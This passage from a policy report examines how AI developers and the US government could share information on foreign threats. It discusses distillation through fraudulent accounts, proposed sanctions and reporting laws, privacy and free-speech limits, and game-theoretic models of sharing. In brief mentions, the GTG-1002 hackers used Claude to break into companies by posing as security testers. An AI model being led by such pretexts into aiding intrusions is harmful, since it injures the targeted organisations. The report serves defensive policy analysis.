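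Supporters can point to other fierce competitors that learned to cooperate. The ISAO Standards Organization's *ISAO 700-1 Introduction to Analysis* (2018), a draft guide for groups that share threat information, recounts how targeted attacks on American defence contractors became more frequent from 2004. The contractors kept competing for business on very thin margins, but their security staff began to work together against foreign state hackers. AI developers are in a similar position, and the distillation exchange suggests that a common foreign rival can lead them to cooperate.

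The precedent is less helpful on who should be in charge. The guide names two bodies that emerged from this cooperation, a joint task force on cyber investigations led by the FBI and a sharing programme for defence contractors run by the Pentagon. Defence contractors also depend on the Pentagon for their income, which gives it influence over them that no agency has over OpenAI or Google.

A small group has some advantages. Six heads of security can know one another personally and settle an urgent question by phone. Each company also sees a large part of the world's use of frontier models, so even two of them comparing logs could expose a campaign. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that three of the six companies were planning a safety standards body without government oversight. Its job would differ from the Forum's, but the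 plan suggests that the rivals are willing to build institutions together.

### What companies cannot see

Even perfect cooperation would leave the developers without some of the evidence, an objection Hersman makes in War on the Rocks. In the hypothetical Ohio case, all six companies could have pooled their logs and found no trace of the planned theft.

Companies can answer part of it, because they have become good at working out who attacked them. On 30 September 2026, for example, OpenAI tied a coordinated distillation campaign to Moonshot. But it relied on traces the distillers had already left on its systems and had no access to their plans.

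Supporters of industry-led sharing rely on government to contribute what it knows about attackers' plans. The IT-ISAC maintains that agencies have trusted ways to give ISACs sensitive intelligence and that nothing prevents them from using these now. This is fair for a list of hostile servers or a general warning about contractors in data centres, which an ISAC could distribute faster and more widely than an agency could. But an agency protecting its source would not send the date of the Ohio theft or the technician's name to a membership body, least of all one with foreign companies in it. It would go directly to the developer concerned. Industry-led sharing allows this, and Meserole told Congress that many developers already have their own voluntary channels to the government, which he wants to strengthen along with the Forum's.

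## The case for binding rules and penalties as well as sharing

Stronger voluntary channels would bring developers more warnings, but developers could still ignore them, and a Chinese company caught distilling their models may lose only a few accounts. CISA can set binding deadlines for civilian federal agencies to fix software flaws that hackers are exploiting, but it can only advise companies to fix them. Some critics of voluntary sharing therefore want AI developers to have legal security duties, and others want to penalise the attackers. Both proposals still depend on sharing, because inspectors and sanctions officials need to know who is attacking and how.

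### RAND's four approaches to developers' security

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven sets of American security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that such rules work less well if any of four elements is weak: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, checks on companies, and penalties or rewards. They outlined three compliance models for AI developers, and a fourth approach that relies on self-regulation and closer collaboration with government.

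| Approach | Run by | Checks and penalties | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards for high-risk developers | A new Commerce Department institute, which Congress would authorise | Inspections, government break-in tests, quarterly risk reports; rising penalties and suspension | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the government | General Services Administration | Outside audits; loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
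| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Outside audits; loss of certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with closer collaboration | Each developer, with government help | None | Low | Low | None |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements. Mandatory standards score highest on security because they would cover every high-risk developer and could require protection against foreign states, but they would also cost the most. Under the second model, a developer could avoid the rules by giving up federal business, so officials could not make them too strict. Companies that write their own certification rules may make them lenient, but they would know what is practical and might take the rules more seriously.

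Self-regulation with closer collaboration resembles current American policy. This approach includes intelligence sharing, break-in tests and help with vetting staff, much like the partnerships in NSPM-11. Mitch and colleagues rate its security benefit as low because it would protect only particular areas, and only at companies that choose to take part.

The invented Ohio case shows what mandatory standards could add. A government tester trying to break in might have found the forgotten network link a year earlier, before anyone had bribed the technician. Then the developer would not have needed a secret warning, and the agency would not have had to endanger its source. Intelligence sharing helps only with plots that an agency or company has already discovered, while a good security standard also protects against undiscovered ones.

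Congress has taken smaller steps. The defence law for 2026, analysed by the Institute for Law & AI, includes security requirements for AI that the Pentagon buys. This is a narrower version of RAND's second model. In July 2026 the House added an amendment to its next defence bill that would give the Pentagon's AI contractors guidance on espionage and insider threats. House Republican Cloakroom's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes this guidance as voluntary. The same month, members of both parties proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

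The European Union's AI Act already legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models and the machines that hold them. Developers can sign a code of practice to show compliance. The code requires them to plan for attackers including outside criminals and insiders, but leaves more room for judgement about foreign intelligence services.

### Military-grade protection

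Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that the leading developers resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary technology companies. He is a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, which makes his call for more of it notable. He would divide models into three tiers:

- Low-risk models would stay unregulated, apart from minimal disclosure.
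- Developers of intermediate models would have to publish information, run safety evaluations and keep sensitive assets such as model weights secret.
- High-risk models would be state secrets, kept in data centres that the government audits, and the people working on them would need security clearances.

Arnold's main argument is that a developer that waits for a warning before starting work would be too late, because secure data centres and trustworthy supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. He cites an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a security consultancy, which described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000.

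The December 2026 security ratings for OpenAI and Anthropic indicated that both were vulnerable to government hackers, which partly supports his argument. But both companies had hired former intelligence staff though no law required it, so commercial incentives have had some effect.

Arnold's top tier would place a heavy burden on developers, who would have to keep many foreign researchers away from their best models and would find it hard to serve millions of customers with a model that is a state secret. He wants to reserve these rules for high-risk models, but his criteria include strategic planning and usefulness for both civilian and military purposes, which could by now describe most frontier models. His plan would, however, remove one obstacle to intelligence sharing, because developers would have plenty of cleared staff who could act on an agency's top-secret warning.

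### The Model Theft Act

Better locks do little against distillation, because the distiller uses the same service as paying customers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), also known as H.R. 8283, would penalise foreign companies that extract key technical features of closed-source American models, whose owners keep the weights private. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April 2026. As Just Security explains, the bill sets out a sequence:

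1. Within 180 days, the government determines which companies have carried out extraction attacks and which have run networks of fraudulent accounts. It also records their methods and any help from their governments.
2. It reports to Congress 30 days later and updates the findings every year for three years.
3. It publishes an AI Model Extraction Attackers List.
4. Officials vote on adding the attackers, and certain companies they own, to the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies generally need a licence to send controlled technology to anyone on that list.
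5. The president may also block the attackers' property, which would freeze their assets in the United States and stop Americans from doing business with them.

The bill would let developers send evidence to the government through a voluntary, confidential channel. Just Security presumes that information would flow both ways in practice, but the bill provides only for developers to inform the government. It also would not help developers warn one another, although a Senate amendment in the Congressional Record (2026) proposes an exemption from competition law for that purpose.

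The assessment could be valuable even if no sanctions followed, because officials would have to examine how much distillation contributed to each Chinese company's models, which the September advisory left unclear.

Just Security sees an advantage in letting the president choose whether to impose sanctions, because he could offer to hold off if a company closed its fraudulent accounts and stopped distilling. But he could also choose to do nothing, especially before a summit with China's leader.

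#### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April. The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), gives the vote as 43 to 0 and lists the House and Senate votes as pending. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass the bill.

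The annual defence bill offered another route for the Model Theft Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, combines military spending with much unrelated legislation. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, names three bills in it that restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines. The Model Theft Act is not among them, but it could fit in the defence bill's divisions for the State Department or "other matters".

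Some lawmakers prefer a milder approach. In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* on a separate proposal for federal guidance on such attacks, with no mention of sanctions.

### Would penalties deter Chinese companies?

FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a lobbying group's endorsement of the bill, argues that the sanctions would make attacks cost more than they yield. Suppose a company expects copying to save it $200 million and sees a 50% chance that the United States will identify it. A penalty would have to exceed $400 million before the company lost money on average. Better intelligence sharing could raise the chance of identification to 100%, but without a penalty the company would still gain by copying.

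The distillation campaigns give this argument some support, since Moonshot continued after Anthropic had publicly accused it, but they do not show that sanctions would have stopped Moonshot. The Commerce Department put Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, yet according to the September advisory the company took billions of tokens from American models in 2026. This was an imperfect test of sanctions, because the department had listed Zhipu for helping China's military, so the company could not expect to get off the list by giving up distillation. A company cut off from American chips may even have more reason to copy American models.

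In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the White House's April plan would deter anyone. He thought its measures were reasonable and would make some difference, but they reminded him of efforts that had failed during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. He expected Chinese developers to work hard to get around the new measures because AI is so valuable.

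Uren wanted stronger limits on chip exports, which he called the only structural advantage the United States has in AI. He pointed out that DeepSeek had delayed its V4 model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had then gone back to Nvidia's. Chip controls also don't require anyone to prove who ran a network of fraudulent accounts. However, some chips still get past them, and FDD Action argues that distillation is another way around them, since a company can copy abilities it lacks the chips to develop. Chip controls and measures against distillation therefore work better together.

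Uren's criticism applies less to blocking sanctions, which the April plan did not promise. Such sanctions could cut a Chinese developer off from American customers, banks and cloud companies, but would not recover what it had already copied. Just Security cites research suggesting that other Chinese developers pick up the copied abilities from published techniques and openly released models. Sanctions on the developer that did the original copying would not easily reach these others.

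#### Who would bear the cost

These measures would also affect American companies. Industry groups worry most about cloud companies, which would have to check whether their customers belonged to a listed Chinese developer. A distiller that already hides behind resellers would not give its real name, so these checks could mainly burden honest customers. Blocking sanctions would also raise hard questions for an American startup that has built its product on one of Moonshot's openly released models. Just Security calls these worries legitimate and suggests licences and transition periods to limit the disruption.

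Other objections concern who would end up on the list. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes concern that the bill relies too much on breaches of developers' terms of service, which are private contracts that vary between companies and can change at any time. The proposed remedy is to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. The article also warns that officials might depend on AI companies' own accusations, and calls for a public summary of the evidence in each case. That would be a sensible safeguard, because a developer could use the confidential channel to help get a competitor sanctioned. The dating errors in the September advisory are another reason to let outsiders check the evidence, although each published detail would also help distillers avoid detection.

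### Legal duties to report

Governments can also require companies to share. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

The definition leaves out most foreign attacks. It covers the theft of model weights only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it has much the same gaps.

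Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The law defines these mainly by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers that follow the more specific code of practice send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights.

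| Foreign attack | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Spies copy model weights, but nobody is hurt | No report required | Report within five days under the code |
| A developer catches a recruited employee before he copies anything | No report required | Probably no report required |
| A rival distils a model through fraudulent accounts | No report required | Probably no report required |
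| Foreign hackers use a model to break into companies | Report only if the harm is catastrophic | Report if the breach or harm is serious enough |

The campaign that GTG-1002 ran through Claude would probably have fallen outside both state laws. It got into only a handful of organisations, and Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries. Even when a state law applies, the report goes to state officials rather than an intelligence agency, though they may pass it to the federal government. These laws protect public safety. To get early warning of espionage, a government would have to require reports of attempted thefts as well as their consequences.

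### Do companies say less when reporting is mandatory?

Supporters of industry-led sharing fear that such a duty would make companies more guarded. A company might send every message through its lawyers. It might also investigate less thoroughly, because it would not have to report a break-in it never discovered. The sharing of early suspicions would probably decline most. An engineer who now mentions a strange 3 a.m. login to a contact at CISA might keep quiet if her email could later be used to show that the company had known about an attack and missed the deadline.

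But companies also stay silent when reporting is voluntary. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had not told the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but they decided this without the FBI's help.

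Defence contractors show that mandatory and voluntary reporting can coexist. They must report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and many also share information through its voluntary programme, which the Pentagon opened to more companies in 2024. In July 2026 the House voted to add a 72-hour deadline for some contractors to report Chinese-linked equipment in their networks, according to the House Republican Cloakroom. However, the comparison with AI developers is limited because defence contractors depend on the Pentagon for income.

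Without published figures on voluntary reports, outsiders cannot measure how much reporting a legal duty would add or suppress. The concern that a duty would discourage reporting is most convincing for suspicions and near misses, which engineers can easily leave out of an email. It is weaker for confirmed thefts of model weights, which companies already have strong commercial reasons to hide. A narrow duty to report such thefts would keep reports of suspicious activity, such as a 3 a.m. login, voluntary. Confidentiality could reduce the remaining reluctance to report, and California already exempts incident reports from its public records law.

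## The case for strict limits, to protect privacy and free speech

A developer that tells the government more about foreign attackers may also tell it more about its other users. Hundreds of millions of people confide in chatbots, and developers usually keep records of the conversations. Civil-liberties groups have long wanted tight limits on what companies share with the government and what officials may do with it, and chatbots strengthen their case. Senator Rand Paul has a separate fear, based on the history of social media, that officials in regular contact with technology companies will influence what Americans can say and read.

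### What a chat log contains

A network indicator such as the Dutch address reveals almost nothing about anyone's private life. But a month of one woman's chatbot conversations might include her symptoms, a draft letter to a divorce lawyer, a payslip she uploaded for help with her taxes and a question about her son's drug use. Her account record adds her name, email address, payment details and the network addresses she logs in from. Some of the most sensitive details concern her husband and son, who may never have used the chatbot.

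Developers already have a reason to share parts of conversations, since CISA asks for malicious prompts and the model's answers in its checklist. Sharing one such prompt does little harm, but an investigator may then want the rest of the conversation, the account's other conversations, and those of any account that used the same payment card. Each request makes sense on its own, but each can bring in more people who had nothing to do with the attack.

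A request about a foreign actor can also be too broad from the start. Suppose the agency in the earlier example sent the developer its list of forty Dutch addresses and asked for the chats of every account that had used any of them. Hosting companies reassign addresses, so one of the forty might have belonged until last month to a VPN, a service that hides its customers' locations. The developer would then hand over the chats of the VPN's customers along with those of the foreign military unit.

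Searching by subject would catch even more people. An agency that knew which production step was delaying a foreign biological weapons programme might ask the developer which users had asked about that step. Nearly all of them would be vaccine makers, researchers or students. American investigators usually need a warrant to read an American's stored messages, which means explaining to a judge why they suspect that person, but no judge reviews their reasons if the developer volunteers the chats.

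Intelligence that agencies give to companies raises fewer privacy problems, but staff vetting is an exception. If an agency wrongly links a job applicant to a foreign intelligence service, she may never hear back from the developer, and she cannot challenge evidence she does not know exists. Researchers with family in China would probably face this risk more than most.

### The privacy fight over the 2015 Act

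Congress heard similar objections before it passed the 2015 Act. In April, the Brennan Center (2015) and 54 other groups and experts urged senators to reject the bill. They argued that it defined threat indicators too vaguely and let companies send innocent people's information straight to the NSA. Other agencies would also have to pass every indicator they received to the NSA automatically. In July, critics warned President Obama that officials could use the data to investigate robbery, arson and carjacking, ExecutiveGov reported. EFF, a digital rights group, added that companies could already share threat information without a new law.

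Congressional leaders put the final version in a spending bill that December. New America's *Omnibus Funding Bill is a Privacy and Cybersecurity Failure* (2015) criticized them for negotiating it behind closed doors. New America's *51 Civil Society Groups and Security Experts Tell Congress They Oppose Cyber Legislation* still objected to the automatic transfers to the NSA and warned that companies would monitor their users more.

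Congress had included some safeguards. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Key Intel Bills Added to Omnibus Legislation* (2015), companies remove unnecessary personal information before they share an indicator, and the Department of Homeland Security checks again before passing it on. The department and the attorney general write privacy guidelines. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, report on how the system works.

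These safeguards have gaps. Inside Privacy's *Congress Passes the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* quotes the duty to remove information about a specific person that is "not directly related to a cybersecurity threat", so the email address of someone who received a phishing message might stay in the shared data. A company also has to remove only information that it knows, at the time of sharing, to be personal.

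The final Act limits agencies' use of indicators more tightly than the critics had feared in July. It does not list robbery, arson or carjacking, but it does let agencies use indicators to respond to threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and to prosecute fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Under another limit, quoted by the law firm Cadwalader, breaking a consumer service's terms is not by itself a cybersecurity threat, so a developer could not rely on the Act to report someone merely for breaking its chatbot's rules.

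In December 2018 the GAO found that federal agencies had met the Act's requirements for protecting privacy. This suggests that the critics' worst fears had not come true in the first three years, although the GAO mainly examined the agencies' rules and procedures. The finding is also weak evidence about whether privacy would be protected if chat logs were shared. The Department of Homeland Security's automated system exchanges indicators in a standard format, so software can check that a field for a network address contains only an address. Chat logs are harder to check because a personal detail could appear in any sentence.

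### Rand Paul's speech provision

Paul, a Kentucky Republican, chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee and has blocked a long-term renewal of the 2015 Act, which has stayed in force through short extensions. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says he would support renewal if Congress adopted his free speech amendment. The amendment would make it illegal for the government to restrict speech by, for example, "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters".

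Senator Rand Paul has a personal grievance as well as a constitutional argument. YouTube removed his video about cloth masks in 2021 and suspended his account for a week, according to his office's *Dr. Rand Paul Introduces Free Speech Protection Act* (2025). His bill would impose severe penalties on federal employees who use their positions to censor protected speech, and would require agencies to publish frequent reports on their communications with content providers. If "content providers" included AI developers, an agency might have to disclose that it had warned one about a foreign spy.

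Paul has pursued this for years. He tried to attach similar provisions to another cybersecurity bill through his *Free Speech Protection Act* amendment (2023). WUKY (2025) reported that in July 2025 he said he would renew the 2015 Act but wanted to bar CISA from involvement in political speech. He accused the agency of helping to suppress dissenting views on COVID-19. In its main case on the subject, the Supreme Court had found no evidence in the record that CISA or the FBI had discussed the pandemic with social media companies. CISA's contacts with them had concerned elections.

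Senate aides told Axios that Paul was confusing the agency with the law because both are called CISA. Axios' *Rand Paul's last-minute demands push key cybersecurity law to the brink* (2025) also describes his draft renewal bill, which would have removed a company's legal protection if a security incident violated its own privacy policy. This could have given AI developers another reason to keep their promises about users' chats, but industry sources said the changes would undermine the whole programme. Friedman's *Sen. Paul floats draft bill to reauthorize CISA 2015* (2025) reports that the draft also removed protections against freedom-of-information requests.

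The aides are right that the 2015 Act has little to do with Paul's complaint, because the law protects the sharing of threat data and gives agencies no power over what people post. Paul has used its renewal as leverage, but he will soon have less leverage. According to Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, Democrats will control the Senate next year, and Maggie Hassan is likely to lead the committee. But Paul's concern about officials' contacts with companies would remain relevant even if his amendment failed.

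### How warnings about foreign influence became a speech dispute

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the FBI and CISA met with social media companies before the 2020 and 2022 elections. The FBI alerted the companies to false information about voting and to foreign influence campaigns. Shortly before the 2020 election, it also warned them that Russia might steal and leak documents, and some companies then banned hacked material.

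A month before that election, several platforms suppressed a report about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter because they believed it came from a Russian operation. The laptop was real, and prosecutors later used it as evidence against him. The Court's account does not show that the FBI asked anyone to suppress the story. But the episode shows that companies worried about a foreign threat can wrongly restrict what Americans read, even without a government order.

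CISA also forwarded other people's reports of election misinformation to platforms until mid-2022. Its messages typically promised that CISA would neither reward nor punish a company for its decision. White House officials were more aggressive about vaccine posts. They pressed Facebook to remove some, while publicly raising possible changes to competition law that would affect the platforms.

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, and two lower courts found that officials had probably coerced or significantly encouraged the companies to restrict posts. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts six to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. To have standing, they had to show that pressure from a particular agency was likely to make a particular platform restrict their posts in future. The platforms had removed similar posts before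 officials got involved, and had sometimes told the White House that posts it flagged did not break their rules.

In *Murthy*, the Court did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment, but the case shows how hard such contacts are to challenge. A chatbot user would find a challenge even harder, because a change in a model's answers is less visible than a missing post. The user may never notice the change, let alone discover that an agency asked for it in a classified meeting.

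The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars CISA and two health authorities from threatening social media companies to make them remove protected speech. It lasts ten years but covers only the plaintiffs' posts on five named platforms, so it does not protect chatbot users. It expressly allows agencies to give companies information that the companies are free to use as they wish. DiResta (2026) stresses in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* that the settlement contains no finding that censorship occurred. She argues that the new administration shared the plaintiffs' account of events and "wanted to lose".

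By then the dispute had helped end some of the government's work on foreign influence. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, whose job was to identify and counter covert foreign campaigns. Her stated reasons were to free resources and "end risks of further weaponization" (Salon, *An invitation to foreign actors*, 2025). She closed it despite years of warnings from intelligence agencies (NBC Connecticut, 2025). A channel for warning AI developers could end the same way if officials used it even occasionally to complain about a model's politics. Supporters of sharing therefore also have reason to want clear limits on it.

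### Where informing becomes coercing

The Supreme Court distinguished persuasion from coercion in *NRA v. Vullo*, a unanimous decision from May 2024 (FindLaw, 2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurers in New York. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, alleged that she told the insurance market Lloyd's she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment.

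Officials may criticise a speaker and urge companies to cut ties with them. They break the law if a company could reasonably understand them to be threatening government action in order to punish or suppress speech. Promising to overlook violations can be as coercive as threatening to prosecute them. Courts consider the official's tone, their power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences, but no single factor is decisive.

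Applied to AI developers, the test might give these results:

| What the official does | How a court might see it |
|---|---|
| Sends a list of addresses that a foreign military unit uses | Information |
| Asks the developer to consider closing an account that the FBI attributes to a foreign spy | Persuasion, if the developer can safely refuse |
| Offers to drop an investigation if the developer closes a domestic critic's account | Coercion |
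| Argues that a model's answers about Taiwan repeat Chinese propaganda | Persuasion |
| Makes the same argument and hints that the developer could lose a government contract | Probably coercion |

Requests to block accounts will often be lawful. In a separate opinion in *Vullo*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, and courts must also ask how it harmed someone's speech. An agency that presses a developer to close an account used to steal passwords is trying to stop a crime. Foreigners abroad also generally have no First Amendment rights. The danger to free speech is greater if the agency misidentifies the account's owner. An American who uses a chatbot to write articles that happen to agree with the Russian government could look much like a paid propagandist.

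Requests to change a model's answers need more caution, because one change can affect millions of conversations. If an agency asks a developer to stop its model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, few people will call it political censorship. A request to change what the model tells people about a war or an election is much closer to what Paul fears. Officials may still argue to the developer that an answer is wrong, as long as they do not threaten it or offer it a favour.

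Users might struggle to enforce this limit. In *Murthy* the Court rejected the idea that people can sue over someone else's censorship simply because they wanted to hear that person. The developer would have a better chance in court, but it may care more about staying on good terms with the government than about one answer. The Court recognised the same problem in *Vullo*, where the insurers had little reason to risk angering their regulator for the NRA's sake.

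### Limits that would still let warnings through

Supporters of sharing reply that developers can describe most attacks without handing over anyone's conversations. Anthropic, for example, recognised distillation campaigns from patterns across many accounts. Another developer could look for the same patterns in its own logs without reading ordinary customers' chats with Claude.

A similar approach works for many kinds of hacking. Knowing that GTG-1002 had posed as security testers was more useful to most other developers than a complete transcript would have been. If a developer needs a malicious prompt's exact wording to test its filters, the sender can remove the rest of the conversation.

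This is safer than sharing a whole chat with the names removed, because the content can still identify someone. A woman who mentions that she is the only vet on a small island has identified herself without giving her name. Minimisation, which means sharing no more personal information than the purpose requires, therefore has to start with deciding whether to share a conversation at all.

An agency and a developer could use private set intersection to check the agency's list of IP addresses against the developer's logs. This cryptographic method finds the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. Scrambling each address would not be enough, because there are only about four billion addresses of the most common type, and a computer could scramble them all and see which ones matched. The developer would also need to limit the length of the agency's list. Otherwise the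 agency could submit every possible address and learn which ones the developer's customers used.

Limits on use would reduce the harm when personal information does get through. A law could let agencies use it only to protect AI systems and respond to threats to life, make them delete it after a fixed period, and require a warrant before they searched it for an American's name. The 2015 Act's broader list of permitted uses offers less protection, because it includes espionage and the theft of trade secrets, the crimes that officials investigating an attack on a developer would already suspect. Enforcing these limits would require inspectors who could see what agencies had searched for.

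Congress could build these limits into a new version of the 2015 Act. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a threat-sharing group, told Roll Call that the Act's definitions should cover distillation attacks. If Congress defined these attacks by account behaviour, such as coordinated requests and shared payment cards, companies could report them without sharing users' chats. A vaguer definition covering any information related to distillation would revive the objections raised in 2015.

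Strict limits would hinder reporting most when the conversation itself is the evidence. Someone asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon may have an ordinary account, a genuine payment card and no links to known hackers, so a developer that could share only patterns might have nothing useful to report. An exception for serious threats to life would let the developer send the relevant messages to the FBI. Someone at the company should read them first to check that the user is not a novelist or a vaccine researcher. That check might take an hour, which could matter in an emergency, but software could still send lists of hostile addresses immediately.

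## Does sharing improve defence? The record in cybersecurity

The four positions differ over who should run the exchange, what companies must do and what agencies may see, but all assume that shared warnings help companies stop attacks. Economists began testing that assumption with mathematical models in the early 2000s, when ISACs were still new. Government auditors have since published years of figures on the main automated US system for sharing threat information.

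### Cheaper security or better security

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that each spend money on security until another dollar would save less than a dollar in expected losses. If they share what they learn, part of each company's spending also protects the other.

In one of their examples, the chance of a breach is 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)), where x is what a company spends and y is the part of its partner's spending that also protects it, both in millions of dollars. Suppose a breach would cost either company $100 million. Without sharing, each would spend $9 million and face a 10% chance of a breach, for an expected total cost of $19 million. If each shared three-quarters of what it knew, each would spend only $4 million and benefit from $3 million of its partner's spending. The chance of a breach would fall to 5%, and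 the expected total cost to $9 million.

Half of that saving comes from spending less on security, so sharing does not always make a company safer. Using a different formula for the chance of a breach, Gordon and colleagues found that a company that shares would cut its security spending by about 8% and its chance of a breach would rise slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. It would still save money overall, as companies that share always do in their model.

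That difference could matter for AI developers. A developer sets its security budget according to what it stands to lose, but a foreign state that copied its model weights could also harm people with no stake in the company. If shared warnings convinced developers that they needed smaller security teams, the developers might benefit while everyone else became less safe.

Gordon and colleagues also found that the companies would stop sharing if they could choose how much to share. If company A tells company B more, B cuts its own security spending and then has less to tell A, so each company does better by sharing less. Gordon and colleagues suggested charging every member of an ISAC for the breaches other members suffer and giving each member a fixed subsidy in return. No ISAC is likely to adopt this, because it would have to measure each member's losses and members would have to accept bills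 for other companies' mistakes.

### A worked example with three companies

Sharing also has direct costs. Staff have to write the reports, and a company that admits to a breach may lose customers or see its share price fall. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) added these costs to the analysis in *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*. They treated sharing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better individually by refusing.

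Suppose each of three AI developers has found a different signature, a pattern that identifies one distiller's accounts. Sharing a signature costs the developer $2 million in staff time, legal risk and lost secrecy, and saves each of the other two $1.5 million. If all three share, each saves $3 million at a cost of $2 million, for a net gain of $1 million. If none share, each gains nothing. The table shows one developer's result in millions of dollars.

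| Other developers that share | Result if it shares | Result if it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 |
| One | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Neither | −2 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, the developer is $2 million better off if it withholds its signature. All three can see this, so none of them share, and each misses out on the $1 million it could have had.

Three changes to the rules might help. The exchange could give signatures only to companies that contribute their own. Legal protection could halve the cost of sharing, to $1 million. Or an agency could reward each contributor with intelligence worth $2.5 million.

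| Rule | If both others share: share or withhold | If neither shares: share or withhold | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 or 3 | −2 or 0 | Nobody shares |
| Only contributors receive signatures | 1 or 0 | −2 or 0 | Everyone shares, or nobody does |
| Legal protection halves the cost | 2 or 3 | −1 or 0 | Nobody shares |
| Contributors also get government intelligence | 3.5 or 3 | 0.5 or 0 | Everyone shares |

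A contributors-only rule can sustain sharing once it has begun, but starting is hard because all three developers would have to join at the same time. If only two took part, each would receive $1.5 million but pay $2 million, so both would want to leave. The exchange would also have to check that contributions were useful, or a developer could send in worthless signatures and collect good ones.

Legal protection alone doesn't change the outcome, because withholding still saves $1 million. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) notes that Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance has seen little change in sharing while the 2015 Act has depended on short extensions. But legal protection does more when combined with a contributors-only rule. At a cost of $1 million, two developers could start by themselves and gain $500,000 each, and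 the third would then want to join.

Government intelligence is the only one of the three that makes sharing worthwhile for a developer whatever other developers do. This works only if the intelligence is worth more to the developer than what it loses by sharing, and if the agency gives it only to developers that contribute. If developers received it merely for joining, they could read the reports and keep their own findings private. But an agency could not decently withhold urgent warnings. If it learned that spies were about to copy a developer's weights, it would have to warn the developer, even one that had never shared anything. Routine briefings or help from government analysts would therefore make better rewards.

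Companies also deal with one another repeatedly. If the others permanently stop sharing once they catch a developer withholding information, withholding gains that developer $2 million once and costs it $1 million in every later round. It would do better to keep sharing if it valued each round at least two-thirds as much as the previous one. But withholding is hard to detect because nobody can see what a company has left out. Naghizadeh and Liu show that cooperation can survive unreliable monitoring if an outside body rates members' honesty or members compare their suspicions.

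The dollar figures in the example are invented, and changing them could change the outcome. For instance, if sharing improved a company's reputation enough to cover its cost, no reward would be necessary. Theorists have produced many such models. A review, *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024), counted 12 studies of threat sharing alone. Evidence from real companies is scarcer, and *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* (Böhme and Laube, 2017) found that many theoretical papers assumed that sharing was beneficial.

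### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA set up Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 to meet the requirements of the 2015 Act. Participants' computers send indicators in a standard format, software checks them for personal information, and CISA passes them on to the other participants without naming the sender. The service is free, and companies can receive indicators without contributing any.

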